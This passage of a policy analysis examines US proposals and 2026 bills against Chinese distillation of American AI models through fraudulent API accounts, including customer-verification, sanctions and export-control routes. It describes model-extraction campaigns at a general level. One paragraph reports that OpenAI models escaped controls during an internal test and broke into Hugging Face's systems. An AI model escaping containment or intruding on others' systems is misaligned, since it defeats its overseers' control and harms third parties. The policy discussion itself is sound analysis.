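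CNAS nevertheless inferred that distillation helps, because well-run companies in a highly competitive market would not keep paying for something useless. It also cited Chinese researchers' remarks about their industry's reliance on shortcuts, and limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which found gains on specific tests. This is decent evidence that the developers find distillation worthwhile, but it gives little indication of how much time they save.

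Mahmood made a stronger argument. Leading Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, and he thought independent innovation would be highly unlikely to produce such a steady gap. But the gap could also result from Chinese developers reading published research, hiring people who have worked at American companies and, as Mahmood himself described, stealing trade secrets. He also conceded it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

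Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that the public evidence did not show how large a role distillation played (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She thought it provided at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up. An article in Just Security argued that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", which is compatible with her view.

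On April 23, the day after Toner testified, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International, he warned that copying could produce much cheaper products that seem to match American models on "select benchmarks". This is a much weaker claim than saying that copiers can reproduce the whole model.

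The inconvenience of customer checks is easier to justify if the benefit is large. Toner pointed out that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate activity and make the products harder to use. If copying saves Chinese developers only a little time, it would be hard to justify asking every small business for its owners' passports.

### Why attention moved to API accounts

Egan and Heim had wanted cloud companies to investigate customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. But a company copying Claude can collect Claude's answers without renting any American computing power, because the model host runs the computers that generate them.

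The computation is also far too small to trigger their kind of threshold. At a trillion operations per token, a plausible figure for a large model, even the high estimate of 400 billion tokens would come to 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 0.4 percent of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The copiers had spread that work over thousands of accounts.

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft would not have helped much either, because it probably excluded companies that only sell answers from a model. It might have applied to the fake accounts on cloud platforms, but covering only those would have encouraged resellers to open more accounts directly with the developer.

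Distillation also gave supporters of user checks a current problem to cite. In 2023 they had argued mostly from what future models might help a terrorist do. By 2026 three large companies were complaining about distillation that had already happened, and the difficulty was that they could not tell which accounts belonged together. If every account had to belong to a different real person or company, a reseller would need more time and money to replace thousands of them. That is probably the best argument for verifying API customers, although its strength depends on how easily resellers can buy genuine identities.

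Computing power remained a concern because, Anthropic argued, copiers still need advanced chips to turn the answers into a better model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, agreed in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It wanted the Commerce Department to consider distillation when deciding on chip exports and to look at copiers' access to American chips in third countries. Checks on API accounts would supplement checks on computing power, since account checks deal with how a copier gets the answers and not with how it uses them.

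### What the policy papers ask for

No American policy paper published in 2026 appears to ask for a law that would make model developers verify their API customers. The main papers and testimonies instead ask for these measures:

| | Voluntary for companies | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Sharing signs of copying; best practices, which could cover verification of business customers | Export restrictions and sanctions on foreign resellers and copiers |
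| IAPS | Cooperation between companies; guidance on detecting and preventing copying | Export restrictions and sanctions; a ban on federal agencies using offenders' models |
| Mahmood | A task force that shares intelligence and best practices | Minimum security standards for AI developers |
| Toner | Sharing threat information, with clearer antitrust guidance | Protection for whistleblowers |
| House Select Committee on the CCP | A center for sharing information | Licenses for cloud access to controlled chips; export restrictions on copiers |
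| Atlantic Council | None | Disclosure of who owns resellers and business customers |

Information sharing has the widest support. A copier can send some requests to OpenAI, some to Microsoft and some to Amazon, so that each sees only a fragment of the campaign. CNAS wanted the companies to set up a forum to exchange "hashes", short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies with matching codes would know they were probably seeing the same campaign, without having to show each other their customers' prompts. Technology companies already use a similar system to find copies of terrorist videos. Copiers vary their wording, as Anthropic's example shows, so the codes would have to match similar prompts as well as identical ones.

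This would let companies detect a campaign without learning the name of anyone involved. It is therefore a partial alternative to identity checks, and less intrusive for ordinary customers.

The companies already share some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law. Toner reported that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of antitrust claims, and she wanted the Justice Department to clarify what they may do. CNAS asked for the same, and for guidance on the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. It noted that guidance could explain the act's exceptions but not add to them. IAPS wanted the government to investigate these legal barriers and recommend changes if necessary.

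CNAS also wanted OpenRouter and similar American resellers to join the forum voluntarily, since they hold the information that links a request to a paying user. CNAS thought the resellers' dependence on American models would give them a reason to cooperate.

The CNAS paper mentions customer verification only briefly. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, bring companies together to write best practices, mainly for smaller developers without good defenses. These "could include guidance on enterprise customer verification". The paper does not specify what developers should ask, which customers they should check or how long they should keep the answers. Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme for cloud companies was far more detailed.

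CNAS was tougher on foreign resellers. It wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to place a foreign routing service on the Entity List if the service lacked "adequate know-your-customer controls" and had also been used for copying. CNAS didn't define "adequate", but the proposal would give a service in Singapore a reason to identify its users. An American service with equally poor checks would face no comparable penalty.

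The bureau would also give American hosts guidance on investigating new resellers that resemble a listed one, for example because they share staff or payment channels. This is the closest the CNAS paper comes to telling hosts which customers to investigate. The National Security Agency would tell companies, where it could, who was behind particular accounts.

CNAS did not propose a mandatory duty for developers, cloud companies or resellers, though its analysis of their incentives could have supported a stronger recommendation. It thought that developers had good commercial reasons to prevent copying of their models, because they lose more from a stronger competitor than they gain from its API fees. Cloud companies have less reason to prevent it, since they sell many developers' models, including those of the three companies that Anthropic accused. Resellers earn money from every request.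 If that is right, a mandatory duty would do more good at cloud companies and resellers than at developers, who would probably do much of the work anyway.

IAPS published two memos on distillation. In the first, published in March, it recommended that the government consider export restrictions and sanctions against copiers. In the second, written before President Trump's visit to China in May, it criticized Kratsios's White House memo for giving no detail on how the government would hold copiers accountable. It also proposed amendments to a House bill on model copying. The amendments would help companies and agencies share information and would require the government to study how to prevent copying, but they would not require developers to identify their users.

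A separate IAPS paper, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, concerns a different reason for knowing who users are. Differential access means giving some groups, such as people who defend computer networks, earlier or fuller access to a powerful model than others get. A developer would need to confirm that applicants belong to a favored group, but it would have to check only those applying for one especially capable model, rather than everyone who wants an API account.

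Mahmood recommended the most demanding rules for developers, but their purpose was to stop spies from stealing models or sabotaging their training. He suggested that Congress let the Defense Department set minimum security standards for all American AI labs, including those that do not work for the military. His only proposal against distillation was a task force of government offices and companies, led by the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, to share intelligence and best practices.

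The Select Committee called in December 2023 for KYC requirements on American cloud companies. Its 2026 recommendations omit these and would require licenses for cloud access to controlled chips. They would also have the government consider export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The committee proposed a legal definition of adversarial distillation that includes getting around a model owner's "identity-verification requirements". A developer with such requirements could invoke them against anyone who copied its model this way, but the definition would not require developers to adopt them.

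Nobody proposed a general duty, likely for several reasons. The developers had asked for help, not new obligations, and could already verify whomever they liked. The copiers had also shown that they could replace accounts quickly, so it made sense to look for patterns across accounts and go after the resellers. Toner warned more generally that policies aimed only at distillation could do net harm if they restricted how American companies sell their products, or drew staff away from detecting more serious misuse such as cyberattacks.

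### Disclosing who owns the buyer

The Atlantic Council's proposal of July 2026 comes closest to a mandatory customer check. It would apply "Know Your Vendor" rules to every reseller and business customer between the developer and the final user, and require them to disclose their beneficial owners. The Atlantic Council called these "requirements", which suggests a legal duty. The duty seems to fall on the resellers and business customers, and the proposal does not expressly require the model host to verify what they disclose.

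The idea comes from the Atlantic Council's research on the spyware market. Its *Mythical Beasts* project mapped that market from 1992 to 2024 and found that sellers set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around restrictions at home. The Israeli company QuaDream, for instance, used a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after export controls limited its sales. The Atlantic Council concluded that governments should regulate the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, because a list of banned companies goes out of date as soon as somebody registers a new one.

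It described the same weakness in the sale of AI models. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in Singapore. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. That list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, and the subsidiaries could lawfully buy access to the models.

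The proposal would require Batu Analytics, the fictional Singapore company, to disclose the holding company that owns 60 percent of it, and presumably the investors behind that holding company. If Batu bought through a reseller, the reseller would have to disclose its own owners too. A host could then discover that two apparently unrelated customers had the same parent. The Atlantic Council also wanted export policy to track company officers and controlling owners with ties to restricted companies, to stop a banned company's managers from starting again under a new name.

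The Atlantic Council left much of the design unspecified. It did not say whether companies would disclose their owners to the host, the government or the public. It gave no ownership threshold, no rules for checking or keeping the information, and no penalty for lying. It suggested starting from a Commerce Department rule that extends export restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. That rule concerns companies with restricted owners, so requiring every business customer to disclose its owners would take much new drafting and perhaps a new statute.

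The comparison with spyware is also imperfect. A spyware company sells an expensive product to a fairly small number of customers, mostly governments, while a model host may have a very large number of business customers. Spyware sellers change their names and addresses, and "Know Your Vendor" rules help buyers learn about sellers. With AI models the buyers are the ones who hide, so OpenAI and Anthropic need to learn about them.

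Ownership disclosure would work best on companies that want to stay within the law, such as a registered subsidiary in Singapore. But in the cases the Financial Times reported, a lack of ownership information may not have been the problem. Google said it permits services in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that ban distillation, and OpenAI said it allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its services where it can enforce its protections. Both companies decided for themselves which owners were acceptable, and disclosure alone would not oblige them to refuse anyone.

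A disclosure duty would be harder to apply to the unauthorized resellers behind the fake accounts, since they already break the developers' terms and would probably not name their owners. For the duty to affect them, the host would have to reject any business customer that had not complied and detect resellers posing as students or start-ups. The host would then be verifying its customers, a duty the 2026 papers did not go as far as proposing.

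## Bills on model copying and frontier AI, 2026

Congress responded to the fake-account campaigns with two bills to punish foreign companies that copy American models. Both count getting past a developer's identity checks as a form of attack, but neither requires developers to check identities.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the first bill, H.R. 8283, on April 15, 2026, with John Moolenaar as cosponsor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a week later. The vote was 43 to 0 and the committee amended the text, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

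Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the second bill on August 5. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act (S. 5252), reuses most of Huizenga's definitions, often word for word. The main difference is that it would require the sanctions that Huizenga's bill would only allow.

| | H.R. 8283, as introduced | BLADE Act |
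|---|---|---|
| Who leads the first assessment | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Entity List | Officials vote on whether to add attackers | Commerce must add attackers |
| Attacks that count toward listing | Those after the first assessment | Past and future ones |
| Freezing attackers' property | The president may do it | The president must do it, or sign a waiver |
| Public list of attackers | Yes, for up to five years | Yes, with no time limit |
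| Duty on developers to verify customers | None | None |

### What counts as an attack

Both bills call adversarial distillation a "model extraction attack". The attacker must extract the capabilities of a closed-source model without authorization, in order to build or improve another AI model. The attacker must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity verification requirements or geographic restrictions that the model's owner has set up
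- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- break terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the answers

Because any one of these is enough, an attack need not involve a fake account. Batu Analytics, the fictional Singapore company, could open an account under its own name and pay its bills, and it would still carry out an attack if it trained its translation model on the answers and the developer's terms forbade such training. The number of answers doesn't matter, because the words "large-scale" appear in the BLADE Act's title but not in its definition.

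The government could infer the purpose of the requests from the circumstances. Both bills mention the requests' volume and timing, a focus on particular capabilities, coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used similar evidence in February. But the same signs can have innocent causes. A company choosing between AI suppliers might send thousands of similar prompts on the day a new model comes out, and the developer might find it hard to tell that company from an attacker, even though it would not be training anything.

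Both bills cover a model only if its owner is American, keeps the weights private, and controls access through an API or similar service. Training on answers from an open-weight model would therefore not be an attack under either bill.

The bills are harder to apply to models that customers reach through a cloud company. A customer who uses Claude on Amazon's service signs up with Amazon, and the first item on the list covers only controls that the owner has set up. But both bills define an owner broadly enough to include a company with a contractual right, such as under a license, to restrict access to one "deployment" of a model. Amazon might therefore count as an owner of the version it hosts. A false identity would count as a misrepresented credential no matter who checked it.

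The bills target foreign "entities of concern", which Hagerty calls "persons of concern". The term covers anyone located in China or Russia, companies with an ultimate parent there, and those under such a company's control. The government could add certain other countries from an existing export control list. The term also covers any foreign person, anywhere, who attempts an extraction attack.

The last category extends the bills well beyond China. The BLADE Act treats everyone located in the United States as a US person, so it would not cover the Stanford researchers who trained a model on OpenAI's answers in 2023. It would cover a team in Zurich that did the same thing against the developer's terms. H.R. 8283 uses the phrase "United States person" without defining it, so its scope is less certain.

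### Sellers of accounts

Both bills also cover the resellers behind the fake accounts. They define a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign person or company that "knowingly and intentionally" creates, maintains or brokers an account for an entity of concern barred by the developer's terms because of its location.

Despite the name, a supplier can meet the definition without committing fraud, and even if its customer copies nothing. Everyone in China who is not a US person is an entity of concern. A Hong Kong reseller that knowingly sold a Claude account to a student in Shanghai would therefore fit the definition, even if the student only wanted help with an essay. The sanctions provisions are narrower, at least for the Entity List, because they cover suppliers that have facilitated attacks.

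The knowledge requirement could discourage resellers from checking customers. Good customer records could be used as evidence against a reseller, and a reseller that never asks where its customers live can say it did not know it was serving anyone in China. Neither bill adopts the approach of Commerce's 2024 cloud draft, which treated willful avoidance of the facts as a sign of knowledge, or CNAS's proposal to count poor customer checks against a reseller.

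American resellers are outside the definition altogether. OpenRouter could keep serving users without identifying them, and neither bill would penalize it for that.

Independent resellers in third countries are a less obvious gap. A Singapore reseller with no Chinese owner that does no copying itself but knowingly sells accounts to a Chinese developer would fit the definition of an account provider. However, the BLADE Act imposes sanctions only on persons of concern, and the reseller would be one only if the Chinese developer directed or controlled it, or if Commerce treated the sales as attempted copying. H.R. 8283 is a little better because its Entity List clause covers entities that facilitate attacks, without that limit, but its power to freeze property has the same gap.

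Both bills have an exception for tools that help people in countries of concern reach the internet "for purposes of freedom of expression". A company does not become an account provider just by creating or transmitting location information for these people, as a virtual private network does when it makes a user in Shanghai appear to be in Tokyo. The exception would not help a company that also sold the user a Claude account, so a journalist in China might keep the network connection and still lose access to the model. The exception mostly clarifies the bills, because a company that only disguises locations does not supply accounts anyway.

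### The assessment and the public list

The government would have 180 days after either bill became law to determine who has conducted extraction attacks and which entities of concern supply the accounts. It would have to estimate the number of attempts over the previous two years, find the account suppliers' offices and data centers where possible, and identify any foreign government agencies that helped. It would also compare detection methods and assess the economic and security effects of successful attacks. It would report to Congress within 210 days of enactment and update the report annually for three years.

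Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an article supporting H.R. 8283, defends this long list of tasks. It predicts that the assessment will establish how central distillation is to each Chinese developer's work, which would help the government match its response to each company's conduct. I think the assessment might also show how much difference identity checks could make if it separated invented identities from borrowed accounts, but neither bill calls for that breakdown.

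The government's findings would still depend on what the companies choose to share. Both bills require officials to consult developers that have been targets of attacks, but the developers' participation is voluntary. OpenAI or Anthropic could provide full logs, a summary or nothing. Neither bill requires developers to keep customer records that the assessment could use.

The government would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The list would not include those that had only sold accounts. Neither bill sets a standard of proof for listing or a procedure for challenging it. The government could not publish a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, so a company could be listed because of evidence that an American competitor had supplied and did not want to release.

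### Sharing information with the government

Both bills would require Commerce to set up a channel through which owners of closed-source models can "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially" report attacks and account suppliers. Neither bill expressly extends the channel to resellers such as OpenRouter.

The channel runs between a developer and the government, so it doesn't address the problem CNAS thought most urgent, which is that each company sees only part of a campaign. Just Security's article notes that the White House's April memo promised to help developers coordinate with each other, but that H.R. 8283 has no matching provision. The article's author works at the Law Reform Institute, which had asked the antitrust agencies for guidance on information sharing between companies. He suggested that Congress add a safe harbor to the bill to protect companies from antitrust claims when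 they exchange narrow security information. Neither H.R. 8283 as introduced nor the BLADE Act has one.

The bills also do not amend the law on disclosing customer records. A developer wanting to send Commerce a suspect's name and payment details would still need an exception under the Stored Communications Act. Gottheimer's Cloud Security Act of June complements these bills by addressing that problem.

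Commerce would also have 210 days to publish best practices for detecting, preventing and responding to extraction attacks. These practices are the most likely way for either bill to lead to customer verification, since Commerce could recommend that developers check business customers' registration papers or ask who owns them, though developers would be free to decline. In October, Johnson (2026) reported on a separate bipartisan bill in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. That bill would similarly have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, develop guidance on distillation attacks, and it would bring companies together on cyber defense.

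### Optional and mandatory sanctions

H.R. 8283 would require an interagency committee to vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, with the first decision due within 210 days of enactment. The committee could decide against listing. The same vote would cover affiliates connected by ownership of 50 percent or more.

The clause covers only attacks and assistance that occur after the government completes its first assessment, an odd limit that the bill's supporters seem to have overlooked. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the first vote could cover only 30 days of conduct. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would not face a vote over the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February unless they did something similar again. Just Security's article describes the vote as covering the companies identified in the assessment, which may well be what Huizenga intended. Commerce could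 in any case list the companies under its existing powers.

H.R. 8283's other sanction does cover past attacks. It allows, but does not require, the president to use emergency powers under IEEPA to freeze an attacker's property in the United States and ban transactions in it.

Hagerty's bill changes "may" to "shall", so Commerce would have to put every identified attacker on the Entity List, along with any subsidiary in which it owned at least 50 percent, and the president would have to freeze the attacker's property. The president could waive either sanction for a particular party after certifying to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest and explaining why. The clause that requires listing still has the heading "Consideration of addition to Entity List", apparently left over from a milder draft. Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking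 Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), the press release for the bill, also describes it as authorizing sanctions, although the bill requires them unless the president grants a waiver.

The case for leaving the choice to the president is that optional sanctions can be used to bargain. The president can delay them, make them depend on how the company behaves, or use them in talks with Beijing. If a Chinese developer closed its fake accounts and gave commitments that the United States could verify, for example, the president could hold off. Just Security's article argues that an automatic trigger would rule this out. However, the article was written before Hagerty introduced his bill, and the BLADE Act's waiver would preserve much of that flexibility, though the president would have to defend any deal in writing.

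An advantage of mandatory sanctions is that officials cannot do nothing. The article acknowledges a long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. But a mandatory penalty may affect the findings that trigger it. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. If Commerce confirmed this under the BLADE Act, the president would have to freeze Alibaba's American property or sign a waiver. Officials who wanted neither would have a reason to call the evidence inconclusive. Under H.R. 8283, they could name Alibaba first and argue about the penalty later, which seems to me a good reason to prefer that bill.

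The fines and prison terms in both bills come from IEEPA and apply to people who violate the freeze. Neither bill makes copying itself a crime or gives developers a new right to sue. An American host that kept serving a blocked company could therefore face a fine under these bills, while the company that copied the model would face only the sanctions.

Some supporters expect more from H.R. 8283 than it can deliver. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argues that the bill closes a loophole through which China avoids chip export controls by copying American models instead of training its own. But a copier still needs chips to train on the copied model's answers, as Anthropic pointed out, and the bill leaves the accounts used for copying open until someone detects it. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) supports the bill and Entity List sanctions because together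 they would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. How much time depends on how far distillation speeds up Chinese developers, which is still uncertain.

### Do the bills give developers a reason to verify?

The reference to identity checks may encourage developers to introduce them. A developer that asks for a passport or company registration can cite a false one as evidence of an attack and ask the government to act.

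The developer gains very little in law, though, because the other two grounds cover nearly every case. A fake name is a misrepresented credential even if the developer never checked it. A customer who gives a real name still commits an attack by training a rival model in breach of the developer's terms. A developer interested only in meeting the definition would add a sentence to its terms of use, which costs almost nothing and deters few customers, and leave its sign-up page unchanged.

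The practical gain is larger, because the government has to establish who an attacker is, and that the attacker is foreign, before it can punish them. Suppose Batu's account sends a million suspicious prompts. If the developer has only an email address and a card number, investigators must trace the card, the internet address and perhaps a reseller. With verified records of Batu's registration and owners, they can start by asking who controls the holding company that owns 60 percent of Batu. Verified records would also help an honest customer show that it was not part of a suspicious group of accounts.

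The developer must weigh that benefit against the cost of checking many harmless customers and losing some of them to a competitor. It would also pay for all of its checks but share the benefit of any sanction against a copier with every other American developer. The bills do not change these incentives. They neither protect a developer that verifies customers from lawsuits nor reduce the government's help to one that doesn't.

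Congress could have protected only developers with a working identity check. That would have given developers a much stronger incentive to verify users, but it would have let copiers go unpunished whenever they chose a developer without one, and small developers might have struggled to meet the requirement. The sanctions could also create pressure to verify customers once Commerce started listing companies, since American hosts would then need to avoid dealing with those companies.

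### The objection to relying on terms of service

Critics have mostly objected to the third ground, breach of a developer's terms. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on H.R. 8283, sets out the objection that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. The report recommends a narrower test, under which conduct would count as an attack only if it combined deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities.

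The objection is serious because the bills in effect let a private company decide which foreign conduct exposes someone to sanctions. If an American developer banned training on its model's answers next month, a Korean university that had been doing so lawfully would become an attacker under the bills if it continued. If the developer gave permission the month after, the university would no longer be one. Two developers could also treat the same research project differently, so exposure to sanctions would depend on whose model the researchers used.

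The bills could also hinder safety research. Researchers abroad might collect thousands of harmful answers from a model and use them to train a small filter to recognize such answers. The filter is "another" AI model, and neither bill has an exemption for models that don't compete with anyone. Both bills exclude training that the owner permits, and some developers might gladly allow the project. But a researcher who wants to expose a weakness in a company's product may not want to ask that company first. 何 reports calls for express protection for safety research and open-source AI.

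A good reply to this objection is that the bills apply only when the terms specifically forbid using answers to train another model and the customer extracted the model's capabilities for that purpose. More importantly, a test that required account fraud would miss copiers who use their own names. Google warned in February that distillers can have legitimate API access. For example, a Chinese developer's registered subsidiary in Singapore could open an account in its own name, pay full price and copy the model at enormous scale, and the narrower test would not count it as an attacker.

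That reply justifies keeping the third ground, but not applying it to projects regardless of size. A minimum scale, or a warning before sanctions, would solve most of the university's problem without exempting the subsidiary. Sanctions are optional under H.R. 8283, so officials could use common sense and ignore a graduate student in Zurich. Under the BLADE Act, once Commerce had identified the student as an attacker, the president would have to block the student's American property or send Congress a certificate explaining why not.

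I think the critics' worries about the public list are harder to answer. 何 writes that the evidence requirements are too weak, that the government might rely on AI companies' disclosures without independent verification, and that Congress should require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The summary could give the number of accounts, the dates, and the reasons for linking the accounts to the named company without revealing the developer's detection methods. Anthropic voluntarily published roughly this information in February. Neither text stops Commerce from publishing such a summary, provided the developer agrees to release its confidential information.

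### The annual defense bill

Congress passes a defense authorization bill nearly every year, so sponsors often try to attach other bills to it. Just Security's article named this as a possible route for H.R. 8283. Huizenga drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 16, to add his whole bill to the House version of the defense bill.

The amendment kept the definitions, the voluntary consultation, the optional sanctions and the unusual limit on the first Entity List vote. Its main change was to move the assessment and the public list from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which already runs the Entity List. Hagerty's August bill also assigned both to Commerce. The amendment added no requirement to verify customers.

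Huizenga's proposal seems not to have reached the House floor. *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments to the defense bill, includes a Huizenga amendment, but it concerns the transfer of missile technology to Australia and Britain. The House did adopt an amendment from Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, telling the Pentagon's AI office to prioritize tracking Chinese AI capabilities. That might help the government judge how good the copies are, but it would not affect who can buy API access.

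*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, this year's drafts cover AI subjects including autonomous weapons, the purchase of AI systems and adversaries' AI capabilities. Negotiators can add text to the final version that neither chamber has voted on, so provisions on model copying could still be added.

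Unless it is included in another bill, H.R. 8283 would need to pass both chambers on its own. As of November 15, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it. The BLADE Act has influential sponsors, including Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, but the Senate does not appear to have acted on it since August. Both bills will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

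### Registering developers and identifying users

Other 2026 bills deal with frontier AI more broadly, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House and Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061). Laws of this kind can require a company to register, test its models or report dangerous incidents without requiring it to verify its customers' identities.

The government can use a register of developers to find out which companies are building frontier models, where to send an inspector and whom to hold responsible. Unlike a customer check, the register doesn't identify the customers who buy access from those companies. There are few frontier developers, and most want the public to know about them, whereas a user register would contain a vast number of people and businesses, and the ones of greatest interest would try to stay off it.

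Registration could still be a useful first step. A regulator can't enforce customer checks without knowing which companies offer the models, and it could ask companies to describe their checks when they register. But a register limited to developers would leave out cloud companies and resellers, which may be the only ones that deal directly with the customer.

The recent debate over the FRONTIER Act has been about a danger that does not involve customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add containment language to the bill because of the incident and was pressing for a committee to take it up in September. Identity checks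 would not have prevented the break-in, because the models were running inside the developer's own test. Rules on containment and on customers might both be worthwhile, but a legislator who has just read about the break-in will probably start with containment.

Another Senate bill, S. 4656, comes closer to addressing access. Its list of AI security events includes dangerous behavior by a model and the discovery of a "failure of access controls" that could permit the extraction or misuse of a model. A network of thousands of fake accounts might qualify as such a failure, but listing it as a security event does not create a duty to verify users' identities. A developer that let anybody open an account with an email address could say that its controls had worked as designed.

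### No direct duty to verify API customers

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have introduced a federal or state bill that directly requires model hosts to verify, record and report their API customers. The closest federal text is still the unnumbered draft that Gottheimer wrote in January 2026, which is separate from his Cloud Security Act of June. The draft would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but it would cover an API only if Commerce interpreted "infrastructure as a service" very broadly.

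The way Congress divides its work is one likely reason these bills target foreigners instead of requiring American AI companies to check their customers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export controls and sanctions, so bills written for them tend to act on foreigners. A general duty to check customers would probably involve other committees, and would raise disputes over privacy and the cost to small businesses that a bill against Chinese copying can avoid. The vote for H.R. 8283 was unanimous partly because the bill directly requires almost nothing of American companies.

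The sponsors also describe developers as victims. Their bills would require officials to consult the "targets or victims" of attacks and to explain how the government is helping them. It would be awkward for the same bill to fine those companies for letting the attackers in. This problem applies less to resellers, which earn money from the traffic, but the bills treat foreign resellers as wrongdoers and impose nothing on American ones.

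A direct duty to verify customers' identities would need several provisions that neither bill contains. It would have to define a model host without relying on the cloud definition, and state whether the developer, the cloud company or the reseller must check a customer who deals with all three. It would also need a trigger, such as a level of spending or access to an especially capable model, because otherwise it would cover even people who briefly try an API. The bills' list of suspicious patterns could serve as a trigger for closer checks. A developer that noticed coordinated accounts concentrating on one capability would then have to identify who was behind them, but most customers would not have to submit identity documents.

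## Export controls and sanctions as a route to mandatory screening

The government could make model hosts screen their customers without passing a law that requires it. If serving a particular company is illegal, every host has to find out whether that company is among its customers. The Commerce Department's Entity List and blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) both work this way. Unlike the customer identification rule for banks, neither sets a procedure, so a host may choose how to check but is liable if it serves a prohibited party.

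In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models without a license. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide.

### How each system creates a need to check

| | Entity List | IEEPA blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An interagency committee, by majority vote | The president declares an emergency; Treasury usually names the parties |
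| Trigger | Reasonable cause to believe that a party threatens US national security or foreign policy interests | Conduct that the president's order describes |
| What becomes illegal | Supplying items covered by the export regulations without a license | Nearly all dealings, including services and payments |
| Fault | None needed for a civil penalty; willfulness for a crime | The same |
| Companies reached through ownership | Those at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, under a rule that Commerce suspended for a year | Those at least 50 percent owned by blocked parties |
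| Screening | Inquiries into the user and its owners, especially for advanced chips | No set method |

The first trigger requires the committee to have "specific and articulable facts" showing that a company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. In Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute called this a relatively low threshold and thought the fake-account campaigns met it. Commerce had already listed the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernization.

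Blocking is broader, and a host could not sell a blocked company API access or take its money.

The two systems have also differed on ownership. Treasury's 50 percent rule applies automatically. Commerce adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026, as part of a trade truce with China. Unless Commerce has extended the suspension, the rule now applies again. The gap mattered because Chinese technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, according to research that Khawam cited.

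If the government blocked the holding company that owns 60 percent of Batu Analytics, the fictional Singapore company, Batu would also be blocked. Adding the holding company to the Entity List instead would restrict Batu only while Commerce's ownership rule was in force.

Treasury leaves the method of screening to each company. For chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its license requirement on where the buyer is headquartered, regardless of where the chips are going. Exporters therefore need "rigorous end-user diligence", including a search for the ultimate beneficial owner, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A model host would have to run similar checks on its customers if selling a model's answers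 counted as an export.

### Why a listing may not stop an API

The Entity List restricts items, meaning goods, software and technology. When CNAS published its paper on June 2, BIS did not count API use of a model as an item. If Commerce listed DeepSeek, an American company would need a license to send it a chip or a copy of a model, but might be allowed to give it access through an API without one. CNAS still expected a listing to create screening obligations and reputational risk. A host that screened its customers and found DeepSeek might therefore have no clear legal duty to close the account.

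BIS's position came from advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, the opinions held that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. They also held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Access through an ordinary model API fits this description well.

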